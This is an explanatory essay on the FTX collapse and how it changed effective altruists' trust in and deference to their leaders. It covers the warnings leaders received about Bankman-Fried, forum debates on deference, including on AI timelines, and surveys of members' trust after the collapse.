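# How the FTX collapse changed effective altruists' views on deferring to leaders

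## FTX, the movement's leaders and deference before the collapse

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It has its own charities, funders and online discussion site, the EA Forum, where users' votes rank the posts. Nobody holds formal office over the movement. Its leaders are the people who run or fund its central organisations, along with a few especially influential writers. Many members are longtermists, meaning they believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They give much of their attention to existential risks (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and to AI in particular.

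In November 2022 the effective altruism movement lost one of its biggest donors when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have misused customers' money. Several leaders had vouched for him, and many members had taken their word for it. Members also relied on other people's views about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A leader who misjudges someone's character may still be honest and good at forecasting, so the collapse did not give members equal reason to doubt every kind of trust.

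### What happened at FTX

Customers of FTX deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrencies. Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017, which made its own bets in the same markets. FTX's terms of service prohibited it from using customers' deposits for its own purposes. Prosecutors said that from 2019 Bankman-Fried had spent billions of dollars of that money on Alameda's trading, his own investments and political donations. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*.

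The money had been reaching EA through the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund for long-term causes, including AI safety. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months of 2022. About $33 million of that went to organisations connected to Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and was the movement's best-known advocate. He was also an unpaid adviser to the fund, and another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, ran it. The fund's whole team resigned in the week of the bankruptcy.

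Bankman-Fried had long been part of the effective altruism movement. MacAskill met him in 2013, when he was an undergraduate, and persuaded him to try "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate the income. He became a large donor to CEA, sat on the board of its US arm until 2019 and worked for CEA for about two months just before he founded Alameda. Alameda drew its first staff and its first funding from the movement. Jaan Tallinn, a major EA donor, lent it $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

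### Who had vouched for him

80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, had long presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. 80,000 Hours (2022) recorded a long podcast interview with him in February 2022 and released it that April. Robert Wiblin, the host, later reproduced the original promotional text in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. The text compared a certain donation of $1 billion with a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. It said a donor should "swing for the fences" because the second option has the higher expected value, $1.5 billion, and called Bankman-Fried's use of this approach "totally rational". After the collapse, 80,000 Hours (2023) described featuring him as a mistake it regretted.

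MacAskill went further, in private as well as in public. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The exchange became public through a lawsuit over the purchase. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that he had only wanted to put the two men in touch, and that he had cultivated Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of a fortune that would have yielded over $100 billion. This explains the introduction better than the vouching, which was a statement about Bankman-Fried's character from someone Musk had reason to think knew him.

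### What leaders had heard

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out. In their planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused to leave, and the executives resigned instead, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

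Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of CEA, was one of those who left. Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that she and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvres to own the whole company and his relationships with subordinates. Karnofsky was by 2023 co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA causes. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who is a close friend of Mac Aulay and once dated her, said on the record that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". In emails among senior figures, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as rumour. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported, from a single unnamed source, that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business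 practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action.

*We need an independent investigation*, a July 2024 forum post that collects the public record, relays a New Yorker report that someone also warned a private Slack group of EA leaders in July 2022 that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. A participant said the group mostly responded by thanking the person for the warning. MacAskill has said he does not recall seeing the message.

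The leaders said little at first. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that CEA's parent charity, Effective Ventures, had commissioned from the law firm Mintz. Karnofsky did not respond. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the report. Someone could have had good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing about the fraud. Even the people who raised the alarm in 2018 told TIME that they had not foreseen a crime on this scale.

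In April 2024, MacAskill said he had learned of the Alameda dispute only after it happened, and that people had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, bad at managing conflict and too ready to double down. He said he had discounted these criticisms for several reasons. The investor closest to the dispute, whom he regarded as the most reliable source, kept some money in Alameda. Those who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX became very successful and attracted leading venture capitalists. Some of the disaffected former staff went on to trade on FTX or to advise the Future Fund. One of them later wrote that by 2022 they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried.

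Commenters noticed that this list of complaints concerns competence, whereas TIME's sources said they had complained to MacAskill about honesty. The two accounts also differ on dates, since TIME reported that some of the warnings reached him in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation. MacAskill said that several people who had left Alameda, or cut their investment in it, checked most of his account and thought it accurate. Nobody has publicly resolved the discrepancy. If MacAskill heard only that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager, he made an error of judgment, but if he heard that Bankman-Fried lied and left this out of his account six years later, members would also have reason to doubt his candour.

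Even by MacAskill's account, hardly anyone was looking at FTX directly. He relied on an investor, former staff and venture capitalists, and the former staff had revised their views because FTX was doing so well. One commenter, huw, objected that the former staff's revised views were worthless as evidence, since staying close to FTX also kept people close to its money. Another commenter, Jonas V, had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% annual risk of losing customers' funds, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He had told someone about several worries, but that person later turned out to have forgotten most of them.

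### Deference and independent impressions

Members of the movement call this kind of reliance deferring, which means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without checking the reasons oneself. An independent impression, or inside view, is what a person would believe from their own assessment of the arguments, before adjusting for what others think. It can still draw on other people's ideas. Sam Clarke, in a comment under his post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), pointed out that someone who hears an argument, finds it persuasive and changes their mind has not deferred.

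In the comments under MacAskill's reflections, Wiblin recalled Bankman-Fried pitching him the idea of putting social media posts on a blockchain. Wiblin's independent impression was that the idea was daft, but he was reluctant to dismiss it entirely because he regarded Bankman-Fried as much more of an expert on blockchains. He said in 2024 that he still endorsed this way of thinking. This is reasonable because nobody can check everything, and a person who refused to defer to doctors, engineers or charity evaluators would make worse decisions and have less time to act on them.

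Forum users were already arguing about how far to defer five months before FTX collapsed. In *Deference Culture in EA*, posted on 7 June 2022, Joey (2022) wrote that he often met highly involved members who deferred on major questions, such as which cause to work on or which career to choose, without looking into them. He traced the habit to organisations like GiveWell, which researches charities full-time so that donors don't have to. He thought giving to GiveWell's recommended charities was exactly right for a newcomer with an established career and little spare time. But he saw a real loss when a woman with years in the movement and several hundred hours of reading, who knows of unusual funding opportunities, still hands her donations to professional grantmakers because she assumes they know better. He compared her to a hobbyist with thousands of hours on engines, who may know more about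 a rare part than the local garage does, while someone who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic.

So on Joey's view, people should defer less as they learn more, and their deference should fall fastest on questions that depend on values. GiveWell can say with some confidence which charities prevent malaria deaths cheaply, but it has no such authority on how much extra income is worth one life saved. A donor who defers on the first question easily ends up deferring on the second without noticing. Joey also worried that if most people defer, only a handful are left to notice what the movement has missed.

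Not everyone agreed that EAs deferred too much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, suspected that EAs defer no more than law students do and are just more likely to admit it, though he too wanted less deference at the margin, especially on AI timelines. Stefan Schubert thought many EAs deferred too little. He argued that people overrate their own opinions and should give other people's beliefs about the effects of an action the same weight as their own.

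A commenter called Emrik replied that giving opinions equal weight can go wrong even between equals. Suppose two equally careful people both start at 10% on some claim, then study separate evidence and end at 50% and 30%. Averaging their estimates gives 40%. But the second person's evidence moved the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. The first person should multiply their own even odds by that factor too, which takes them up to about 79%. This depends on the evidence being separate. If the second person had merely heard the first one's opinion and lowered it, the first person would have no new evidence to update on.

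### Whom people trusted on AI

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to transform the world or match humans at most work. In 2022, these timelines and estimates of the risk from AI were obvious topics on which to defer to others, because the arguments were long and technical and few people had time for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done most to develop and popularise the case that AI might destroy humanity, and in 2022 Yudkowsky began to write as though catastrophe were virtually certain. On 19 June, Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He cited Yudkowsky's old forecasts. By 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology no later than 2010, with human extinction as the default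 result. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with little computing power. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he worried about "deference cascades", in which newcomers absorb a famous person's alarm from people who had themselves absorbed it.

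Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and in later reflections on the post he conceded that he had not properly defended his overall claim about how much to defer. One critic replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that anyone with a cleaner one had probably never made a large claim. The critic thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been ahead of nearly everyone in recognizing those. Garfinkel accepted the point about originality, but he thought the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. In his view, having an idea first does not make someone well calibrated about it. He also noted that Yudkowsky's despairing essay of that spring had shaken people despite containing no substantial new arguments. If so,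 Yudkowsky's belief itself had moved them, which is a direct sign of deference.

In October Clarke raised a problem that would remain even if everyone chose reliable people to trust. He wrote that many people in the community quoted timelines, but few had worked out their own and hardly anyone said where theirs came from. He suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's figures as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

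Suppose one researcher studies the question and settles on 2040, and nine colleagues adopt that date because they trust her. A newcomer asks all ten and hears 2040 each time. If a single careful forecast is typically off by ten years, the average of ten independent forecasts would typically be off by only about three (ten divided by the square root of ten), so the newcomer will expect an error of about three years. But she has heard only one independent forecast and should allow for an error of ten. Now an eleventh person, who has done separate work of equal quality, says 2060. Averaging all eleven answers gives a date just short of 2042, while averaging the two independent forecasts gives 2050. The newcomer's estimate is about eight years too early and she is far too confident in it, even though nobody lied or reasoned badly about AI.

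One commenter had run into something similar in 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, but almost none could explain why. The ones he pressed had heard it from clever acquaintances, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. A good forecast can spread through deference, but the people repeating this one had added no evidence for it.

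Clarke attached a survey to his post asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and 91 users of the EA Forum and its sister site LessWrong answered in October 2022. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the top two answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own inside view, and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as the next answer. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was behind a widely used forecast based on "biological anchors", which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with biology. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, with another gap between them and everyone else. The results were much the same when first choices scored three points, second choices two and third choices one. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped Cotra, Christiano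 and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions, so there were fewer separate sources than names.

The survey is weak evidence about the wider community. Respondents selected themselves, and people with their own views may have been more likely to reply. They did not say how much weight they gave each name. The high count for "myself" is the least reliable figure, because respondents had to decide how much checking makes a borrowed view independent, and it is flattering to say one has done that checking. Some of the people lower on the list may also have been deferring to those at the top.

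The answers also predate the collapse, although Clarke and McCaffary did not publish them until 30 March 2023. Respondents gave them in October 2022, when Bankman-Fried was still in good standing, so the ranking cannot reflect any reaction to his fall. Neither MacAskill nor Beckstead is among the five leading names, and Karnofsky is the only one of the five who appears in TIME's account of the people whom Alameda's staff had warned. A member who lost all confidence in MacAskill's judgment of people that November would have had no direct reason to give up a date taken from Cotra.

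## What forum writers argued after the collapse

### Whether leaders had earned their power

Five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Deogin (2022), a committee member of the local group EA Oxford, asked the movement's leaders to explain how they made decisions, in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*. Deogin had assumed that members left money and influence to a small circle of people because those people were "uniquely good at making decisions, noticing risks to the EA enterprise". Their better judgment seemed to justify letting them answer to nobody. But they had missed the danger from one of their own biggest donors, and Deogin also counted against them the failed 2022 congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a candidate from within the movement. If leaders were no better than anyone else at spotting risks, members had lost their reason for giving them so much unchecked power.

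This complaint was about competence, so it would apply even if every leader had been honest. Deogin acknowledged that many of the questions might have innocent answers.

Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and had assessed applications for the grantmaker EA Funds, answered Deogin's questions one by one. He thought Deogin was imagining a command structure that hardly existed. He said that the Coordination Forum, a yearly invitation-only retreat for senior people, had no official agenda and made basically no decisions, and that nobody had ordered Flynn to run for office. He later corrected his answer about Flynn, after further conversations suggested that several moderately influential EAs had urged Flynn to run and that Flynn had little personal desire to. The correction supports Deogin's case more than Habryka's, since it shows how respected people can steer someone without formal authority.

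Habryka called MacAskill's vouching for Bankman-Fried in texts to Elon Musk "a straightforward mistake" but said MacAskill had every right to make it as a private individual. S.E. Montgomery disagreed, arguing that MacAskill's words carried the movement's reputation and that he was trying to bring one of its largest funders into the purchase of Twitter. MacAskill had told Musk that Bankman-Fried could easily put in $1 billion to $3 billion, and perhaps $8 billion to $15 billion with outside financing. Members expected much of Bankman-Fried's fortune to go to longtermist causes, but they had not been consulted.

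Deogin also asked why MacAskill had taken up none of the reforms Zoe Cremer had proposed to him in person. Cremer and Luke Kemp had written *Democratising Risk*, a paper criticizing how EAs approach existential risk. Habryka guessed that MacAskill hadn't thought the proposals were good. Habryka himself considered many of them "catastrophic if adopted" and doubted that any would have helped with FTX, but didn't give his reasons. Another forum user thought some of Cremer's proposals were necessary but not enough for a movement of this size.

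Habryka regretted not sending Robert Wiblin a message about the 80,000 Hours interview that presented Bankman-Fried as frugal. When the interview was released, Habryka knew that Bankman-Fried had a private jet and one of the most expensive apartments in the Bahamas. He drafted a message asking why on earth Wiblin had told that story, but decided it was too angry to send. He later thought it possible that Wiblin hadn't known. Habryka wrote that the message probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud, but it might have made Wiblin notice that something was wrong.

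### Saying "that doesn't make sense to me"

Another forum writer thought that members were learning the wrong skill by combing their memories for red flags. The writer argued that an odd remark looks like a red flag only to a listener who is already suspicious. Before that, it is something a respected person said that doesn't quite make sense, and the listener has to decide whether to mention it. If people voice doubts only about those they suspect of wrongdoing, raising a small doubt starts to sound like an accusation. So people keep quiet, and nobody puts together the small doubts that might reveal real wrongdoing.

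The writer listed "excessive deference" among EA's problems, along with passivity and a lack of reward for working out one's own view, and saw the same habits in AI alignment research. The writer also called EA's leaders "unusually correct", but was criticizing the habit of deferring, which would be bad even with excellent leaders. If a leader is right nine times in ten, a listener who stays silent when something seems wrong will usually avoid a mistake, but he never learns why his objection was wrong, and one time in ten the leader's error goes uncorrected.

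One commenter defended the silence, arguing that most people's first impressions are wrong and that somebody has usually thought further about the subjects EAs care about most. More half-formed objections would waste readers' time and make careful work harder to find. The commenter added that Bankman-Fried was brought down by his main competitor, who knew the business better than almost anyone, rather than by a naive questioner. The commenter wanted better governance instead, such as sound accounting and protection for grantees whose funder collapses, because these limit the damage without anyone having to predict the next scandal. The writer replied that votes, tags and a short note on how sure one is could help separate good objections from bad, and asked why the story of Alameda's 2018 split had been kept quiet for so many years.

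In *My updates after FTX* (2023), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised readers to try to apply more scrutiny when someone who seems to be on their side is doing unusually well. MacAskill and some of Alameda's former staff had applied less scrutiny when FTX took off.

### Money, seniority and dissent

*Doing EA Better* repeatedly raises the worry that people who voice objections could lose income. About ten anonymous EAs, most of whom worked on existential risk, published the post of more than 20,000 words in January 2023. They had written most of it before FTX fell, and some had been uneasy since 2017. The collapse therefore didn't change their minds, but they thought it strengthened their case and made other members more willing to listen.

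They attributed deference partly to a belief, which they thought many EAs held, that ability is a single scale on which some people rank higher than others. If so, it makes sense to find whoever ranks highest and adopt their opinion, since a second opinion from someone lower down adds little. But if people with different training notice different things, a mixed group can catch errors that its cleverest member would miss. They cited research on collective intelligence in support, and complained that EA recruits heavily among young white men from elite universities who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics.

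They also accused EAs of mistaking seniority and power for expertise. Their example was Bankman-Fried, whom people regularly asked about everything from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was having made a lot of money. To keep prominent people from swaying a group, they suggested the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see one another's reasons.

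*Doing EA Better* attributed the lack of open dissent mainly to funding. Open Philanthropy, and FTX before its fall, dominated the funding of many kinds of existential risk work, and grantmakers knew one another. An applicant who admitted to heretical views might lose every funder at once, so it was rational to keep quiet. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" by writing their paper. According to *Doing EA Better*, several senior figures had tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend funders. *Doing EA Better* also cited a pseudonymous entry in a recent contest for criticism of EA, which had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Bankman-Fried and won nothing. A related comment giving reasons to be wary of him was heavily downvoted, and the commenter eventually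 deleted it.

The forum's voting system added to the problem, since some established users had 10 or even 16 times the voting power of others. Suppose 13 people with one vote each like a critical comment, and two senior users each take nine points off it. A newcomer who sees a score of −5 from 15 votes will wrongly conclude that ten people disliked the comment and five liked it. The forum also hides comments whose scores fall below a threshold. The writers wanted each person to have one vote.

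Habryka had already addressed the funding question as a grantmaker in his reply to Deogin. He said that he often marked applicants as too conformist and had seen almost nothing at EA Funds or Open Philanthropy that he would call punishing dissent. But he conceded that grantmakers struggle with ideas expressed in unfamiliar vocabulary and sometimes find them embarrassing.

*Doing EA Better* accepted that such assurances were sincere but argued that they were insufficient. Both sides could be describing their experience accurately, because if critics don't apply for grants, grantmakers have no rejections to notice. This also makes the charge hard to test. Much of the post rests on personal experience, which readers can't check because its writers understandably stayed anonymous.

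### Who was in charge

In June 2023, MacAskill (2023) wrote in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that nobody ran the movement, and that no person or organisation considered itself responsible for EA as a whole. He called it a "do-ocracy", in which things happen because somebody decides to do them. This was the case although Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for building the movement, and the 17 people he listed as senior figures, himself included, had all worked there or held senior posts at Effective Ventures.

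MacAskill warned members against assuming that better-informed people had thought everything through, especially when something wasn't happening. If he was right, members who supposed the leadership had vetted Bankman-Fried were relying on a check that nobody might have been responsible for. MacAskill was nervous about saying this because he expected readers to think he was disowning his responsibility as a leader.

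He leaned towards decentralising further, with more large donors and a wider range of public figures. One of his reasons was that if the views of a few early thinkers become the default and are wrong, the movement will struggle to reason its way to better ones. But he thought a central body would be better at dealing with bad actors, who can harm everyone. He planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK, to stop giving the opening and closing talks at EA's main conferences for the time being, and to discourage people from treating him as the face of the movement.

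One commenter accepted MacAskill's facts but drew the opposite conclusion, rating EA about eight out of ten for centralisation because a very small group controlled it in practice, even though no one did in law. MacAskill had offered academic philosophy as a model, where the American Philosophical Association runs conferences and has little power. The commenter argued that if the association controlled 70% of philosophy grants, and unelected officials ran its conferences and journals, everyone would call philosophy highly centralised. Another commenter replied that EA's organisations make their own plans and that Open Philanthropy doesn't use its money to dictate to them.

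Forum writers disagreed about whether a funder has power if it chooses not to use it. If *Doing EA Better* is right about self-censorship, such a funder still has power, because applicants adjust to what they think it wants before it says anything.

### The case for keeping trust

Many forum users thought the critics were concluding too much from one disaster. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, quoted from the deleted blog of Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, to show that apparent honesty and goodness can be misleading. He thought EAs who blamed themselves were exaggerating their importance.

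Duncan Sabien, who had spoken at several EA conferences but didn't consider himself an EA, wrote that he trusted the movement about as much as before. He argued that people tend to feel something must visibly change after a plane crash, and often it should, but sometimes the system was fine and three one-in-a-thousand events happened to coincide. He expected any attempt to coordinate thousands of people to produce an occasional disaster, and he thought that enough vigilance to rule one out would bring everything to a halt. He added that EA had used up its "one freebie" with him and that he would owe the critics an apology if a second disaster came.

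An anonymous user replied to Sabien with a list of people and organisations they now trusted less, with CEA and MacAskill at the top. The user thought MacAskill's early statements had played down both the event and his closeness to Bankman-Fried. But they now thought more highly of some other prominent EAs, including Wiblin, whose statement seemed to them a sharp contrast to MacAskill's. The user still supported EA's principles.

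*Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* also cautioned members against overreacting and warned them about long-standing opponents who were using the collapse against EA. One commenter thought the warning about opponents was harmful. Critics' motives don't affect whether their predictions come true. Suppose a member had given a 20% chance to the critics' claim that EA's structure invites a crisis of leadership, and thinks such a crisis is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After such a crisis, the member's odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%, even if the critics are spiteful. The commenter admitted that some critics had made vague predictions and sharpened them afterwards. A prediction vague enough to fit almost any outcome should barely change the odds.

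Others argued over how surprising the collapse was. One supporter of the post called the collapse a black swan, an event so unusual that people might learn little about EA's culture from it, and said that most cryptocurrency insiders had considered FTX respectable. Another user found this absurd, because FTX was an unregulated offshore exchange whose owner also openly ran a hedge fund.

*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, mostly drafted in February 2023, complained that some leaders and grantmakers had changed their views too little, and noted that their influence depended on their roles in EA. In the comments, one reader compared EAs to someone who lends out a car that the borrower then uses in a robbery. In this analogy, the owner should be embarrassed about misjudging the borrower's character but isn't to blame for the robbery. Another commenter estimated that EAs make up about one person in a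 million but produced one of history's ten worst frauds, which is 100,000 times what their share of the population would predict. That figure is less damning than it looks because it rests on a single case, and any group that small would get a similar figure if it happened to include such a fraudster.

One forum user argued that EA should go on trusting people by default, because trust makes cooperation easier and that benefit may outweigh an occasional betrayal. The user added that the inquiries after FTX had found very little untrustworthy behaviour in the rest of the community, which if anything vindicated the community's trust. A commenter replied that most of the questions had gone unanswered because of legal advice, and that without a public, independent investigation, the evidence was compatible with anything from no mistakes to wilful blindness.

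### The call for an investigation

The Mintz inquiry into Effective Ventures' dealings with FTX involved dozens of interviews and tens of thousands of messages and documents, according to *EV updates*. The charity withheld the details to protect people's confidences and its own legal privileges. It also paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In the announcement, the charity acknowledged that knowledge of the fraud wasn't the only concern.

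Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' US arm in 2023. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, published the following April, Kagan (2024) attributed her decision to serious disagreements with the board and with EA leaders about FTX. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reforms or investigations after the fraud came out. She asked for an external investigation with public results, and for clarity about who, if anyone, led EA. Kagan had watched the response from inside, and her criticism went beyond Deogin's doubts about leaders' competence to question their willingness to face their mistakes.

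Rob Bensinger had been asking the same thing in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024). He wanted someone to be paid to establish the facts, not for EAs to punish themselves over a fraud that investors with money at stake had also missed. A person involved in EA's early response said this hadn't happened because lawyers had told people not to talk, old promises of confidentiality got in the way, and a court might subpoena whatever witnesses said. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and didn't find it very interesting. Bensinger concluded that they were probably less opposed to an inquiry than he had feared.

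A commenter under Kagan's post doubted that an inquiry would teach EAs much about preventing fraud, arguing that no sensible bank would rely on its executives hearing rumours, or respond to a fraud by trying to improve its rumours. The commenter preferred to ask companies whose founders earn to give to adopt some of the controls that the law imposes on public companies. Habryka answered that EA's leaders still seemed to be relying on rumour, and that a careful account of how it had failed might persuade them to build something better. Another reader objected to the word "rumour", because Alameda's former staff had reported dishonesty they had seen firsthand. This reader also wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dodgy and had backed him anyway because the upside was so large, which an inquiry could answer even if it did nothing to prevent the next fraud.

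*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, published anonymously in July 2024, made the most detailed case for doubting leaders' candour. It criticised leaders for being slow to disclose even harmless facts, but said it was very unlikely that any of them had known of the fraud or should have foreseen it. By 2017, before Alameda existed, Bankman-Fried was one of 80,000 Hours' four largest donors and had given at least a tenth of all the money the organisation had raised, yet its published list of FTX-related mistakes left this out.

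The author also questioned leaders' claims of reform. Zach Robinson, the new head of CEA, had cited changes to the board and staff in the *Washington Post* as evidence of better governance. But one of those changes was Kagan's departure, and she had left because she thought the reforms were inadequate. Habryka said he didn't know of any staff member CEA had dismissed over FTX.

That October, Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, described how the organisation had changed since mid-2022, when it housed around a dozen projects with a single in-house lawyer and its volunteer boards did the work of executives. It had since hired chief executives and a legal team, begun background checks on donors who gave above a certain amount, and strengthened whistleblower protections. It was also closing down by turning its projects into separate organisations. Britain's charity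 regulator had finished its inquiry and found no major problems in practice.

Background checks on donors are an improvement, because they reduce the need to take a leader's word about someone like Bankman-Fried. The complete replacement of both boards is harder to interpret. Robinson attributed the departures to burnout, conflicts of interest over FTX, a misconduct claim and disagreements with leaders, so they don't show that anyone lost a post for trusting Bankman-Fried. He acknowledged that the charity's restrictions on what staff and board members could say had probably made some people feel it was hiding things. The charity had no plans for another investigation.

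## What surveys of trust found

### The December 2022 survey

Most members of the movement never post on the forum. The research organisation Rethink Priorities could reach more of them because its regular EA Survey was already open when FTX collapsed in 2022. Working with CEA, it added a section on the crisis and offered a separate link to people who had already finished the survey. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, published by Rethink Priorities, reports that 3,567 people completed the main survey and that 1,312 answered the FTX questions during December 2022, 1,012 of them within the main survey and 300 through the link.

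Rethink Priorities told a commenter that about 80% of the people who reached the FTX section in the main survey agreed to answer it. Before the collapse, 83% had agreed to answer other optional questions, so few people seem to have been avoiding the subject. The response rate was much lower among people who had finished the survey before the section was added and were given a link to it. If 1,012 people were 80% of those asked in the main survey, about 2,300 others had finished earlier, and at most 300 of them (13%) came back. Those who did may have had unusually strong feelings about FTX.

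Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10 and tried to recall how satisfied they had been at the start of November. On average, current satisfaction was 0.54 points lower. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than they recalled being, 53% gave the same rating for both and 4% were more satisfied. Most of those whose rating fell lowered it by one point.

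The main survey had been collecting ratings since before the FTX news broke, and these also fell afterwards, among both more and less engaged members. This comparison doesn't rely on people's memories of the time before the collapse, which those upset about FTX might remember as better than it was. However, different kinds of people may have answered early and late.

Among respondents, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda employees. The crisis left 58% with concerns about central organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and 48% with concerns about the people leading them. Only 25% had concerns about EA's principles. Large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations, Open Philanthropy most and CEA least.

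These answers don't show what kind of trust people had lost. A respondent who thought MacAskill had been naive about Bankman-Fried would have said yes, and so would one who thought MacAskill was hiding something. Either might still have trusted a leader's opinion about AI.

### Who kept the most trust

The more priority people gave to longtermist causes, the less concerned they were about the organisations, their leaders, the community and EA's principles. They also trusted the central organisations more, although for CEA the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who favoured work on global poverty and mental health were more concerned about all four. The crisis still affected longtermists, who had just lost a major funder and were somewhat more likely to say that it had harmed their mental health in the short term.

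Longtermists were also more satisfied with the community in general. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found a correlation of 0.25 between satisfaction and preferring longtermist causes to near-term ones. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction fell. Longtermists kept more trust in the organisations, but their satisfaction seems to have dropped about as much as anyone else's.

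The survey counted AI risk among its longtermist causes, so the people with the most reason to care what EA's leaders thought about AI were probably among those whose trust the collapse reduced least.

The most engaged members were less worried than others about EA's principles but more worried about its organisations and leaders. Compared with less engaged members, they had more trust in Open Philanthropy and less in CEA. Less engaged members were slightly keener for the community to look very different. On a seven-point scale of agreement, mildly engaged people averaged around 4.2 and highly engaged people around 3.7.

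### The dispute over how bad this was

Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction "significant, but small" and found several of the results encouraging. In June 2023 Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, summarized this and other surveys. He said the collapse hadn't affected sentiment towards EA very much overall, but acknowledged that it had affected trust in leaders. His summary also covered students and the general public, most of whom had never heard of EA.

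Several forum users thought the figures for members were alarming. One argued that average scores on satisfaction scales usually fall between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would give a community 3 out of 10 leave it and don't fill in its surveys. A drop of 0.54 is 6% of the full scale but more than a fifth of that narrower range. A researcher replied with another measure of the change, adding the 42.7% of people who had been more satisfied before the collapse to half of those who reported no change (another 26.6%), for a total of 69.3%. The total would have been 50% if equal numbers had become more and less satisfied.

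In October 2023 a pseudonymous forum user published *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* The post argued that the official framing was too mild, and it looked at what people had done as well as what they said. It pointed out that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, a figure missing from the survey's summary. Before the collapse, the EA newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month, and it was now losing 153 a month. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate a share of their income, were down by about 70% on 2022. The number of people donating through EA Funds had grown year on year every month from 2017 until December 2022, but by September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier.

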